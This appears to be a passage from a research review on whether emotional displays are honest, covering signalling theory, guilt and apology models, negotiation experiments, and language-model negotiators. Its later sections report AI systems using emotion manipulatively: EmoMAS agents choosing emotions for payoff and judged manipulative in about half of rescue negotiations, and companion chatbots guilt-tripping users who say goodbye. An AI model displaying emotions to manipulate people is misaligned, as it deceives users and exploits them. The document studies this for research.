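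If the same mechanism produces sympathy and the sympathetic face, a mutation that removes the sympathy also removes the face, so a mimic that shows the face without the sympathy never evolves. Koliofotis considers whether evolution could have built separate mechanisms for the face and the behaviour. He replies that natural selection usually modifies what already exists, so the two mechanisms would probably share parts, and a change to one would disturb the other.

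This is plausible for blushing, which few people can do at will, but less so for scowls and smiles. Koliofotis doesn't test it, and he calls it an open question which emotions have distinct markers at all. Even if he is right, that isn't enough to support the honest-display assumption, which requires display to match emotion every time. Frank claims only that people who have an emotion look different on average from people who don't.

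### Are displays leaks or tools?

In the common-cause argument, displays are leaks from an inner state. Paul Ekman's theory of facial expression starts from the same idea. In his account, each basic emotion triggers a characteristic expression. People learn rules about when to mask it, but they mask it imperfectly, so traces of the felt emotion escape.

Alan Fridlund rejected this view in *Human Facial Expression* (1994), arguing that people use displays to influence an audience. Alice can scowl to warn Bob that there will be trouble unless he backs off, whether or not she is angry. If Fridlund is right, a display is better evidence of what an agent wants or is about to do than of what it feels.

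His best-known experiment, *Sociality of Solitary Smiling* (1991), measured people's smiles while they watched a pleasant film. Some watched with a friend, some alone, and some alone but believing that a friend was watching the same film in another room. People smiled more when they were with a friend or believed a friend was watching elsewhere, but they didn't report feeling happier. So an imagined audience can change a display without a matching change in reported emotion. The result doesn't rule out an influence of emotion, and a theorist who believes that emotions leak into expressions can answer that the rules about masking emotion are looser in company.

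Fridlund's view also allows for honest displays. Observers have little reason to respond to a scowl that predicts nothing, and a display they learn to ignore no longer influences them. But if displays are tools for influencing others, Alice's honesty depends on her incentives.

### When a display costs something

A display can be honest because faking it is too expensive. This is the idea of a costly signal, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi introduced in 1975 as the handicap principle. Let B be what an agent gains if observers believe its display. The display is honest if

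cost when the emotion is felt < B < cost when it is not felt.

Suppose that an angry Alice loses 1 point by loudly scolding Bob, since she is upset anyway, but a calm Alice loses 4, since she has to pretend to be angry and then sit through a quarrel she doesn't want. If she gains 3 points when he gives way, she scolds him only when she is angry, so Bob can trust that she is angry when she scolds him.

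The honesty of a display depends on the stakes as well as on the display itself. If Bob's place in the queue becomes worth 5 points to Alice, she scolds him even when calm, and he can no longer tell whether she is angry. If the place is worth only 0.5 points, she keeps quiet even when angry. A modeller who finds honest displays in a low-stakes simulation can't assume they will stay honest when there is more to gain.

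If observers punish the fakes they discover, the expected penalty makes faking less worthwhile without burdening honest agents. Koliofotis distinguishes such punishment from handicaps, which are displays that are themselves a burden to produce, and from indices, which an agent can't produce without the quality they indicate. He classes Frank's emotional markers as indices. On this account, a blush is trustworthy because a person without the emotion can't produce it, however little effort blushing takes.

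### When a display is free

An ordinary scowl takes almost no effort and is hard to verify. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still carry information, but only to the extent that the two sides' interests overlap.

Their standard example applies to the queue if Alice's anger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Bob sees her display and decides how far to give way. He wants his response to equal her anger, but she wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, her bias. If Bob believed the exact numbers Alice displayed, she would add her bias to each one. Bob would learn to subtract it, Alice would add more, and Bob could no longer learn her exact anger from the number she displayed.

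Broad categories can survive where exact numbers can't. The largest number of levels, N, that Alice can convey credibly is the largest whole number for which

2N(N − 1) × bias < 1.

| Alice's bias | Levels of anger she can convey |
|---|---|
| 0 | no limit, so she can show the exact value |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, so Bob learns nothing |

With a bias of 0.05, the three levels are roughly 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. Bob responds to each with its midpoint. Suppose Alice's anger is 0.1, so she would like a response of 0.15. If she honestly shows the lowest level, Bob responds with 0.07. If she pretends to be moderately angry, he responds with 0.30, which is further from what she wants, so she has no reason to exaggerate.

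This kind of honesty is coarser than what Noe assumes, which is that an observer receives the exact value of each emotion. In the cheap-talk model, exact honesty requires a bias of zero. Even a bias of zero doesn't guarantee it, because there is always another stable outcome in which Alice's displays are uninformative and Bob ignores them.

Cheap talk seems to help people more than this theory predicts. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014) note that strangers often build trust through cheap talk about their intentions and emotions, and that people who have broken trust can often regain it with promises and apologies. This may be partly because many people dislike lying, which gives them a reason to be honest that an agent without such scruples would lack.

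### When agents meet again

Repeated meetings can make honesty pay even when displays are free. Suppose Alice can gain b once by faking anger. Observers catch the fake with probability q. If they do, they stop believing her, and this costs her v in every later round. A discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures how much the next round counts compared with the present one. Her expected loss is

q × (vd + vd² + vd³ + …) = q·v·d/(1 − d),

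so honesty pays if

q·v·d/(1 − d) ≥ b, or equivalently d ≥ b/(b + qv).

Suppose the gain from faking is b = 3 and the later loss is v = 1. The chance d that another round follows determines how many rounds Alice and her observers can expect to have together.

| Chance that observers catch the fake (q) | Smallest d at which honesty pays | Expected number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.5 | about 0.86 | 7 |
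| 0.1 | about 0.97 | 31 |

The threshold stays the same if Alice fakes in every round until someone catches her, because each fake has the same gain and the same expected loss as the one before. A series of fakes is therefore a bad bet whenever a single fake is.

Customers in a grocery queue may never meet again, so d is low. They can't see directly whether Alice was angry, so q is also low, unless she gives herself away by scowling at everybody or backing down when Bob talks back. Colleagues at a taxi rank see each other every day and have a better chance of noticing such signs. Observers can also decide how closely to look. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes an arms race in which the losses that cheats cause encourage closer scrutiny, while the gains from cheating encourage better manipulation. The race could end in a standoff or with one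 side ahead, so q need not stay at the value a modeller starts with.

### Guilt and fake apologies

Evolutionary models of guilt explain in the most detail when an honest emotion can survive among fakers. In *The Evolution of Guilt*, O'Connor (2016) argues that guilt can benefit individuals both before and after bad behaviour. Beforehand, the prospect of guilt can stop an agent from cheating partners who would retaliate, or keep it committed to a joint project when something easier comes along. Neither benefit depends on anyone seeing the guilt. Afterwards, guilt leads to apology, and an apology works only if the other side believes it.

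Rosenstock and O’Connor (2018), in *When It’s Good to Feel Bad*, model the apology. Pairs of agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the inspection example: 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 against 0 when only one defects. After each round, another follows with a fixed probability. In their main simulations it is 0.95, which gives 20 rounds on average. In 1% of cases an agent does the wrong thing by accident. There are five strategies:

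- Cooperators always cooperate.
- Defectors always defect.
- Grim triggers cooperate until their partner defects, and then defect for good.
- Guilt-prone agents behave like grim triggers, but they apologise if they defect by accident and forgive partners who apologise.
- Fakers always defect and apologise every time.

Without apologies, a single accidental defection between two grim-trigger agents leads both to defect for the rest of the game. Two guilt-prone agents can recover from such an accident, but their readiness to forgive also makes them vulnerable to agents that fake guilt.

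A simplified version of the model, without accidents or apology costs, shows how often a faker's apologies must succeed for faking to earn more than honesty. Two guilt-prone partners earn 2 points each per round, or 40 each over an average of 20 rounds. A faker earns 3 per round while its partner believes its apologies, and 1 per round after the first apology that fails. If 90% of its apologies succeed, it exploits its partner for about 7 rounds and earns about 34 points, less than it would have earned by being honest. If 99% succeed, it earns about 54. The break-even rate is close to 95%, but it drops to about 67% if the partners play only 4 rounds on average.

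Guilt-prone agents can therefore read emotions fairly poorly and still keep fakers out, if they meet the same partners often and never forgive again after spotting a fake. Rosenstock and O'Connor reach the same qualitative conclusion in the full model, where guilt is stable under a wider range of conditions when interactions are longer and apologies are harder to fake.

If fake apologies succeed too often, requiring agents to give up points when they apologise can still make faking unprofitable. Suppose every fake apology is believed. A faker then earns 3 points per round minus the points it gives up to apologise, compared with about 2 for a guilt-prone agent, so each apology has to take away more than 1 point to make faking unprofitable. Guilt-prone agents lose little from this because they apologise about once in a hundred rounds, while fakers apologise after almost every one. Rosenstock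 and O'Connor also explain the difference by noting that an apology gets a guilt-prone agent a long period of cooperation, but gets a faker only one round of cheating before it has to apologise again.

Making apologies costly can also hinder the evolution of guilt. A strategy that is stable once everyone has adopted it may still be unlikely to take over, so the researchers ran 10,000 simulations from different starting populations and measured how often guilt-prone agents won out over defectors. Of the apology costs they tried, 0.4 was best for guilt when 95% of fake apologies succeeded, and 0.2 was best when 90% did. When fakes succeeded less often than that, any cost made guilt less likely to evolve, because it burdened honest apologisers without deterring many fakers. Guilt did better still when the cost was higher for fakers than for guilty agents, as might happen if partners demand extra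 amends from anyone who seems insincere.

Faking apologies is never a stable strategy in this model. If fakers drive out the guilt-prone agents, plain defectors replace the fakers, because defectors don't give anything up to make apologies that nobody is left to believe. Honest guilt isn't guaranteed either, because a population of defectors is always stable, however much an apologiser must give up and however hard an apology is to fake. The guilt-prone strategy combines apologising with forgiving others who apologise, and Rosenstock and O'Connor acknowledge that they don't explain how the two came together.

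Guilt can also lead an agent to punish itself. *Social manifestation of guilt leads to stable cooperation in multi-agent systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) models agents whose offences are counted. When the count reaches a threshold, a guilt-prone agent relieves its guilt by reducing its own payoff. Agents that do this regardless of their partner lose out to agents without guilt. Cooperation can thrive when guilt-prone agents punish themselves only if a partner who defects does the same. Guilt then has to be visible to survive, because each agent must find out whether its partner shows guilt too.

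### What changes in software

Rosenstock and O'Connor suggest that models like theirs can help designers of artificial agents keep cooperation stable, whether or not human guilt evolved in the same way. The same incentives apply to any group of agents that learn or copy the most successful behavior, but artificial agents lack the natural obstacles to faking. A program can broadcast an anger of −4 as easily as one of −2, so its displays are cheap talk by default. Cheap talk is enough to keep displays honest among agents that share a goal, but not among agents competing for places in a queue.

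The common-cause defence is also weaker for software. Koliofotis's argument depends on sympathy being hard to remove without losing the sympathetic face. But if a program computes the felt emotion and the display separately, a programmer can rewrite the display without changing the emotion. Designers can prevent this by using one value for both, as in Noe, so that every display is an index. They can do this only for agents whose code they control, not for any that outsiders bring into the simulation.

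Designers could instead charge agents for displaying emotions. A fee works in the apology model because fakers apologise much more often than honest agents. A flat fee on displays of anger would separate real anger from fake only if fakers also displayed anger more often than honest agents or gained less from it. Otherwise, the fee would mostly stop mildly angry agents from showing their anger.

Unlike a human face, software can be designed so that its emotional displays can be checked. The program can record each felt value before the agent chooses its display, and an auditor can compare the two in a random sample of cases. If faking a display gains an agent 3 points and the auditor checks one display in ten, a fine of 30 points makes the expected loss equal to the gain, even if the agents never meet again. The record must contain the value that actually drives the agent's behaviour, and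 the agent must not be able to write the record itself, since it could then falsify it.

Penalties also work only if agents stay identifiable. *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals* (Streb and Torrens, 2012) models markets where people care about what they say as well as what they earn, and finds that honest agents don't make trade more likely unless a "traceability condition" also holds. Identity is a particular problem for software agents, because an agent that loses its reputation may be able to return under a new name. Its future loss v is then zero, so no discount factor makes honesty the better choice. A deposit that each agent pays on entry and forfeits if an audit exposes a fake would restore the penalty.

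## Do people and artificial agents fake emotions when it pays?

Bargainers have an incentive to fake emotions because a convincing display can win them a better deal. Researchers have therefore studied strategic emotion mostly in people who haggle over prices or divide money, and more recently in language models that do the same.

### Anger that the other side believes

Faking an emotion can pay only if showing it has some effect on others. Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2004) found in *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* that people concede more to an angry opponent than to a happy one. In their first experiment, 128 students in Amsterdam each sold a batch of mobile phones to a buyer they couldn't see (van Kleef, 2004, *Emotion in social conflict*, gives the details). They had to agree on the price, the warranty and the service contract, and the best possible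 deal earned the seller 760 points.

The buyer was a computer program that made the same sequence of offers to every seller. After the first, third and fifth rounds, the seller read a message announcing the buyer's next offer. In one group, the first message began "This offer makes me really angry". In another, the messages expressed happiness, and in a third they mentioned no emotion.

| Buyer's messages | Seller's average demand (points) | Fall in demand, first to last round | Seller's impression of the buyer (1–5) |
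|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 490 | 210 | 1.68 |
| No emotion | 540 | 173 | 2.75 |
| Happy | 553 | 122 | 3.55 |

Sellers who faced an angry buyer became angrier themselves, but they still gave way. The second experiment showed that they gave way because they used the buyer's emotion to estimate the worst terms it would accept, and adjusted their demands to match. If the buyer was already making large concessions, its anger made no difference.

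Nobody felt the anger in these messages, but the sellers had good reason to think it was real. Van Kleef told them that the buyer didn't know they could read its messages, so that they wouldn't suspect the buyer of faking or exaggerating. The experiment therefore measures how an emotional display affects someone who already assumes it is honest.

### Anger that looks fake

Côté, Hideg and van Kleef (2013), in *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations*, removed that protection by letting people see the angry person. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations* describes one of the experiments, in which students tried to sell a used car over what they thought was a video call. The buyer was an actor whom the researchers had filmed making the same offer in three ways. In one film he was neutral. In another he looked angry but stayed calm inside, which psychologists call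 surface acting. In the third he made himself feel real anger by remembering something that had once angered him, which they call deep acting.

Sellers who saw the surface acting demanded more than those who saw the neutral buyer, because they trusted him less. Deep acting instead made the buyer seem tough, and sellers demanded less. Surface acting also raised demands in a face-to-face negotiation.

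The deep-acted anger met the honest-display assumption because the actor felt the emotion he showed. But he was angry about an old memory, and the sellers conceded even though his anger had nothing to do with the car. A negotiator who can make himself angry on demand can therefore mislead others without showing anything he doesn't feel.

Posed anger may not always backfire. The sellers in the video experiment all watched the same actor, so the result may partly reflect his acting skill. The trained actress in Reed and DeScioli's experiment also posed her anger, and she still got better offers. In a typed message, the receiver can't see a face that might reveal the anger is fake.

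### People who inflate their anger

In these experiments, researchers scripted the anger, so they show how people respond to it but not whether people fake it unprompted. Andrade and Ho (2009), in *Gaming emotions in social interactions*, tested whether they do. Innovations Report's *Don’t Worry, be Angry*, a press release on the study, describes the procedure:

1. One player, the proposer, divided $10 with an anonymous partner, the receiver, who had to accept the split. All the proposers kept the larger share.
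2. The receiver reported how angry this made them, on a scale from 0 to 100.
3. The same pair prepared to divide another $10. This time the receiver could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.
4. Before the offer, the receiver reported their anger again. Half the receivers knew that the proposer would see this second report.

The receivers whose reports would reach the proposer exaggerated their anger. One explained, "I did it on purpose in order to be treated more fairly." Receivers who reported more anger also got better offers. Half the receivers gave a second report that stayed private, and their answers rule out the possibility that people simply get angrier when asked twice.

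In a later experiment, exaggerating anger stopped working because proposers who realised that receivers might be pretending ignored the reported anger altogether. Cheap-talk theory predicts this when the sender has a strong reason to exaggerate. Andrade and Ho also let receivers choose between reporting anger and reporting how far the offer fell below their expectations. Most chose anger, perhaps because an angry person might reject a profitable offer out of spite.

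Anger may have been popular partly because the alternatives were weak. Van Dijk, van Beest and colleagues (2018), in *Communication of anger versus disappointment in bargaining*, offered 39 students 20 of 100 chips and asked how angry and how disappointed they were. The students then answered again, knowing that the other player would see their answers before making a final offer. Average disappointment rose from about 60 to 74 on a 100-point scale, while average anger stayed just under 40. Individual changes in anger varied widely, so some students probably exaggerated their anger while others understated it. The experiment had no group that answered twice in private. It shows which emotion people prefer to exaggerate, but not whether exaggerating it gets them a better offer, because the other player always refused to improve the offer.

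Showing disappointment is safer than showing anger for somebody with little power. Anger works as a threat, so its effect depends on how much harm the angry person can do. Van Dijk, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) found that the effect of anger depends on whether the other side expects a low offer to be rejected. When a rejection would have cost the proposer very little, receivers who expressed anger got worse offers.

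People also judge some fakes more harshly than others. *So You Want Me to Believe You're Happy or Angry?* finds that negotiators treat opponents who hide anger behind happiness better than opponents who claim to be angry while they are happy. Bob may think Alice is polite if she smiles through her irritation, but if she pretends to be irritated, she is trying to take something from him.

### Agents with a separate face

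A program that stores its felt emotion and its displayed emotion as separate values can fake emotions without any motive. Matthias Rehm and Elisabeth André built "lying agents", animated characters that mask one emotion with the expression of another while small facial cues hint at the deception. A designer can also put a filter between the two values. A simple filter subtracts an amount that depends on the audience from the felt value, so an anger of 4 might appear as 4 among friends and as 1 in front of a superior.

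Other characters have no internal emotion value to hide. *Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues* (Chawla, Clever and colleagues, 2021) summarises an experiment by Celso de Melo and colleagues in which people played the prisoner's dilemma against a computer agent. People cooperated more if the agent displayed guilt after exploiting them than if it smiled. The program needs only a rule that links an outcome to a facial expression, and the players responded to the guilt it displayed even though no appraisal had produced it.

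### Language models with assigned emotions

A language model can negotiate in ordinary sentences, so an emotion can affect both its words and its decisions. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had language models buy and sell 350 real products, from groceries to houses. For every negotiation, they gave the buyer and the seller each an emotional state: anger, fear, sadness, surprise, happiness or neutral. In the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, they named the emotion, added a line on how to behave and told the agent to show the emotion throughout. Neutral agents received no such instructions.

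The buyer's budget was 20% above the retail price in half the trials and 20% below the seller's wholesale cost in the other half. With the lower budget, no deal could satisfy both sides, so the right response was to walk away. The design had 75,600 negotiations for each of five models, covering 36 pairs of emotions, two budgets and three repetitions.

| Buyer's assigned emotion | Deals (%) | Buyer or seller limits aside, rejections (%) | Average discount in completed deals (%) | Discount averaged over all negotiations (%) |
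|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.9 | 30.3 | 10.1 | 2.9 |
| Neutral | 15.3 | 56.9 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| Surprise | 13.1 | 55.7 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Sadness | 6.4 | 59.1 | 10.0 | 0.6 |
| Fear | 3.5 | 54.9 | 17.4 | 0.6 |
| Anger | 0.4 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last column multiplies the share of deals by the average discount, so a failed negotiation counts as a saving of zero. By this rough measure of the buyer's utility, happiness is the best emotion to assign, although fearful buyers got bigger discounts when they reached a deal. Only half the trials allowed a deal, and happy buyers closed a little under 60% of those. The seller's emotion mattered less, partly because the buyer had the final say. Deal rates ranged from 6% with angry sellers to 18% with surprised ones.

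Some of the behavioural lines suit only one side of a negotiation. The one for anger includes "resist aggressive discount requests", which makes sense for a seller but not a buyer. This could have distorted the results, but Luca and colleagues also ran the experiment with only the emotion's name and found the same pattern. Angry buyers again reached a deal in about 0.4% of negotiations and happy buyers in about 29%. All five models are old by late-2026 standards, so newer ones may respond differently.

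Anger failed in *Deal Me Maybe* even though it helped van Kleef's computerised buyer. Van Kleef's program made the same offers whatever its messages said, so the anger was only a display. In *Deal Me Maybe*, the instruction to be angry also changed the buyer's decisions, and the buyer usually broke off the talks after about six rounds. Luca and colleagues report that sellers lowered their prices fastest for angry buyers, which would fit the findings on people. But they divide the total price drop by the number of rounds, which makes prices seem to fall faster in short negotiations. They then divide by one average price for all products, which lets the most expensive houses dominate the result.

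A buyer prompted to be angry, like this one, isn't faking anger in the sense of displaying it to mislead. The buyer didn't choose to look angry, and a seller who took its anger as a sign that it would walk out would usually have been right. The assigned emotion works more like a felt one because it pushes the agent's words and actions in the same direction, though this doesn't show whether the model has a matching internal state. To mislead the seller, the buyer would have to choose its emotion for the effect on the seller while basing its decisions on something else. The person who writes the prompt can still choose an emotion strategically, for instance by making a shopping agent cheerful because cheerful agents close more deals.

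### Emotions chosen as moves

Long, Liu and Xu (2026), in *EmoMAS*, built a negotiator that does pick its emotions for their effect. On each turn, it goes through the following steps:

1. A language model reads the opponent's latest message and labels it with one of seven states: joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise, disgust or neutral.
2. A game-theory component looks up the opponent's emotion in a payoff table and recommends the reply worth the most to the negotiator. Joy in reply to joy is worth 4 points. In reply to anger, surprise or a neutral tone is worth 2, and more anger is worth 1.
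3. A Q-learning component recommends emotions that have earned high rewards in similar situations. A situation consists of both sides' current emotions, the phase of the negotiation and how far apart the two sides are.
4. A coherence component asks a language model how plausible, appropriate and strategically useful each emotion would be as the next step.
5. An orchestrator combines the recommendations and picks one emotion, and the negotiator writes its message in that tone.

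The orchestrator scores each recommended emotion by adding up the three components' confidence in it, weighted by how reliable each component has been:

score(emotion) = Σ reliability × confidence.

Suppose an agent's game-theory, Q-learning and coherence components have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their confidence in a neutral reply is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, and their confidence in a sad reply is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5. The neutral reply wins with a weighted total of 0.46 to 0.41. If the Q-learning component then proves more reliable and swaps weights with the game-theory component, the sad reply wins by 0.51 to 0.38, and the agent sounds sad although nothing sad has happened to it.

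None of these steps appraises an event to determine how the agent feels about it. The program stores the negotiator's "current emotion", but this is only the last emotion it displayed. The agent therefore has no felt emotion for the display to match or contradict, and the honest-display assumption can't be stated for this agent without adding one.

Long and colleagues tested the system on debt collection, surgery scheduling, a rescue robot negotiating waiting times with disaster survivors, and a home robot negotiating bedtime with a student. Each setting had 100 scenarios, and language models played the opponents. The success rates below are for negotiators running on GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model.

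| Setting | No emotional guidance (%) | Prompt to use emotions strategically (%) | EmoMAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Surgery | 86 | 77 | 84 |
| Rescue | 25 | 26 | 65 |
| Bedtime | 60 | 75 | 75 |

EmoMAS greatly raised the rescue robot's success rate but did not raise the scheduler's, and in the bedtime setting a simple prompt did as well as EmoMAS. The terms of the agreements improved less clearly, since the 95% confidence intervals for EmoMAS and for the agent without emotional guidance overlap in all four settings. Strategic emotion looked more useful against opponents that used pressure tactics such as deadlines. In the surgery setting, such opponents cut the unguided agent's success rate to 20%, while EmoMAS succeeded 50% of the time.

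The more interesting result concerns what the components did when they negotiated on their own. Long and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the rescue negotiations for manipulation, meaning deceptive or coercive tactics, and for whether the emotion in a message fitted the offer that came with it. Against opponents that applied pressure, the results with GPT-4o-mini were:

| How the agent chose its emotion | Emotion fitted the offer (%) | Manipulation (%) |
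|---|---|---|
| Highest payoff in the table | 64.7 | 61.5 |
| Q-learning from rewards | 65.7 | 56.3 |
| Psychological coherence | 90.2 | 42.4 |
| EmoMAS (all three) | 78.6 | 51.4 |

Agents that chose emotions for their payoff manipulated more, and their emotions fitted their offers less often. This is the closest these experiments come to showing that an incentive makes language-model agents less honest. Honesty also seems to have led to fewer agreements. Against ordinary opponents, agents using the coherence component reached agreement in 46% of rescue scenarios, compared with 65% for those using the payoff table. However, the judge was a language model, and its category of manipulation includes threats and exaggerated promises as well as false emotions. Long and colleagues also give no manipulation score for the agent without emotional guidance, so it is unclear whether choosing emotions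 strategically made agents more manipulative than they would otherwise have been.

No person negotiated with EmoMAS, and people may react strongly to an agent that changes its emotion from turn to turn. The Harvard Program on Negotiation describes experiments by Marwan Sinaceur and colleagues in which people conceded more to a counterpart that alternated between anger and happiness than to one with consistent emotions, because the unpredictability made them feel they had no control.

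### Companions that don't want to say goodbye

Companion chatbots already make emotional appeals to people. These apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, offer friendship or romance with a simulated character. Most earn money from subscriptions, advertising or purchases, so their makers gain when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user tries to leave.

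They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Between 11% and 23% of conversations in three datasets contained a farewell, and in long conversations the share rose above half. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave, and the app can still reply before they do.

The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion and then saying goodbye. Of the replies to 1,200 farewells, 37% used one of six manipulative tactics. Some tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), while others tempted the user to stay with something they might miss, such as a selfie the companion claimed to have taken that day.

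In controlled chats with a total of 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity, or out of anger at being held back, which prompted them to reply, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. A company that measures only session length would count this as a success, but the tactics also made people more likely to see the app as manipulative, to say they would leave it and to speak badly of it, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive.

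When an AI companion pleads with a user not to leave, it displays sadness or need, but there is no evidence that it has a matching state. A designer may have written the tactic into the app, training may have rewarded replies that kept users talking, or the model may have learned it from human dialogue and fiction. De Freitas and colleagues point to the commercial incentive, but researchers can't distinguish these explanations by auditing replies.

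### Who does the choosing

In people, the link between incentive and faking is fairly direct. Andrade and Ho's receivers exaggerated their emotions when their report would reach the person about to decide how much money they got, but they stopped benefiting once that person suspected them. Poor acting lost trust that a neutral face would have kept. An emotional appeal from one of the companion apps can work and still do damage, since users who resent it may reply anyway.

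In studies of artificial agents, the incentive to fake emotions has mostly influenced the designers rather than the agents. Luca and colleagues assigned the emotions in *Deal Me Maybe*, and Long and colleagues wrote the payoff table in EmoMAS. Only the Q-learning component learned to favor certain displays because they had earned rewards, and it had no emotion of its own to misreport. A closer test would repeat Andrade and Ho's design with a language model. Researchers would give the model an emotional state, record its private report, and then let it choose what to tell an opponent who controls its reward.

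## How accurately can a felt emotion be read from a display?

Faking an emotion helps the faker only while the other side can't tell it from a real one. Whether Bob can tell depends partly on how closely people's displays match their feelings, and partly on how well he classifies those displays. He might recognise every scowl in the queue and still wrongly think Alice is angry, because she also scowls when she is adding up her shopping.

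### How closely faces follow feelings

Tzeng and colleagues cite a large review of the evidence on faces in *Noe*. In it, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, examine what they call the common view, which is that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a distinctive set of facial movements. For anger, these are lowered brows, raised upper eyelids, tightened lower lids and tight lips. An observer could infer anger from this face only if it met four criteria:

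- Reliability: angry people make the face much more often than chance would predict.
- Specificity: people don't make it when they are sad, confused or trying to influence somebody.
- Generalisability: both patterns hold across cultures and situations.
- Validity: there is independent evidence that the person really is angry.

In a typical experiment, researchers show people a film clip or photograph meant to evoke an emotion, ask them what they feel, and record which facial muscles move. Barrett and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 76 such studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Scientific American puts the figure for anger at about 35%, even counting partial scowls, so an angry person usually doesn't scowl.

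Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, reached similar averages. The full predicted expression accompanied the emotion in about 13% of cases, and a full or partial one in about 23%. They also found a correlation of 0.30 between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted expression. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

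These figures show how often angry people scowl, but Bob needs to know how often scowling people are angry. To work that out, he also needs to know how often people scowl when they aren't angry, which Barrett and colleagues found that most published studies don't report. The available evidence is discouraging. Psychologists long took the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of real happiness, but people can produce it on purpose when they aren't happy. In one study of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 showed this smile, all of them while interacting with somebody. Facing an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did, much as Fridlund would expect.

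Barrett and colleagues found no physical measure that reliably identifies an emotion. In anger, for instance, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Most of the studies comparing feelings with facial expressions therefore rely on what people say they feel. Random errors in those reports would make the link between feeling and face look weaker than it is.

### Is a correlation of 0.3 large?

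Defenders of Ekman's basic emotion theory interpret the same numbers differently. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, point out that the association is about 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of meta-analytic effects in personality and social psychology. They also criticize Durán and Fernández-Dols for leaving out studies that followed the same person across different moments, and for excluding studies of amusement from the main test of happiness. Witkower and colleagues expect the association to be stronger with these studies included.

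They have a good case that feelings and faces are related. But Bob wants to judge one person's feeling from one face, and an association can be large by the standards of psychology and still be of little use for that. Suppose he scores both feeling and display in standard deviations from the average, and that the relationship between them is a straight line. His best estimate is then

felt = 0.30 × display.

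With a correlation of 0.30, if Alice's scowl is 2 standard deviations stronger than average, he should guess that her anger is only 0.6 standard deviations above average. Using displays this way makes his typical error about 5% smaller than if he guessed the average for everybody (√(1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.95). The honest-display assumption requires a correlation of 1 and a display that matches the feeling in size.

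The 0.30 figure covers only the expressions that the theory predicts, and other facial movements may be informative too. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used neural networks to analyze 45,231 videos of people reacting in North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish between emotional experiences. An observer who knew these dimensions might read emotions more accurately than one who looked only for the predicted expressions.

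Regular links between facial expressions and situations are weaker evidence about feelings. MindBlog (2020) quotes the abstract of a study of 6 million videos from 144 countries, in which each of 16 expressions had its own typical contexts, such as weddings or sporting competitions. These associations were 70% the same across 12 regions of the world. But a wedding guest may smile because guests are supposed to, so the result links expressions to occasions without showing what people feel.

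### What observers agree on

People agree fairly well on which emotion a posed face is meant to show, particularly if they can choose from a short list. In the 1960s, Paul Ekman read brief stories to members of the Fore, a remote people in Papua New Guinea, and asked them to show how their faces would look in each story. He then played videos of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose from six emotion words, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

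| Emotion the Fore posed | Students who chose it (%) |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 73 |
| Sadness | 68 |
| Anger | 51 |
| Disgust | 46 |
| Surprise | 27 |
| Fear | 18 |

The Fore posed these faces on request, so there may have been no felt emotion for the students to identify. The students were matching each display to the emotion the poser wanted to convey, which tests the accurate-perception assumption but not the honest-display assumption. Barrett and colleagues argue that an observer recognises an emotion only if the other person is verifiably in that state. By this standard, much research on "accuracy" has measured agreement between people.

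In Barrett and colleagues' summary of studies in urban, industrialised countries, agreement about which emotion a face shows is moderate to strong when people pick from a list of words, but only weak to moderate when they use their own. Agreement also falls across cultures. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea and Maori in New Zealand tend to read the wide-eyed, gasping face, which is supposed to express fear, as a threat. An observer who mistakes fear for a threat also misjudges what the other person is likely to do next. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* likewise reports little evidence of universal emotion perception in two studies in northern Tanzania.

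Observers also rely on more than the face. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, people rated photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, sometimes with the scenario and sometimes without. The scenario affected which emotion they saw. The actors' expressions also varied, and only those for fear, happiness and surprise were even moderately reliable and specific.

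### Telling genuine expressions from posed ones

People who pose an emotion tend to produce a clearer version of it than people who feel it. Barrett and colleagues compared two posing studies, which included students from Canada, Gabon, China and India, with the evidence on spontaneous faces, and found that posed faces were often much closer to the textbook configurations. One explanation is that people pose a shared stereotype of the emotion, learned from cartoons and posters. A fake scowl may therefore be easier to recognise than a real one, and tests with posed faces probably overstate how well people read each other in everyday life.

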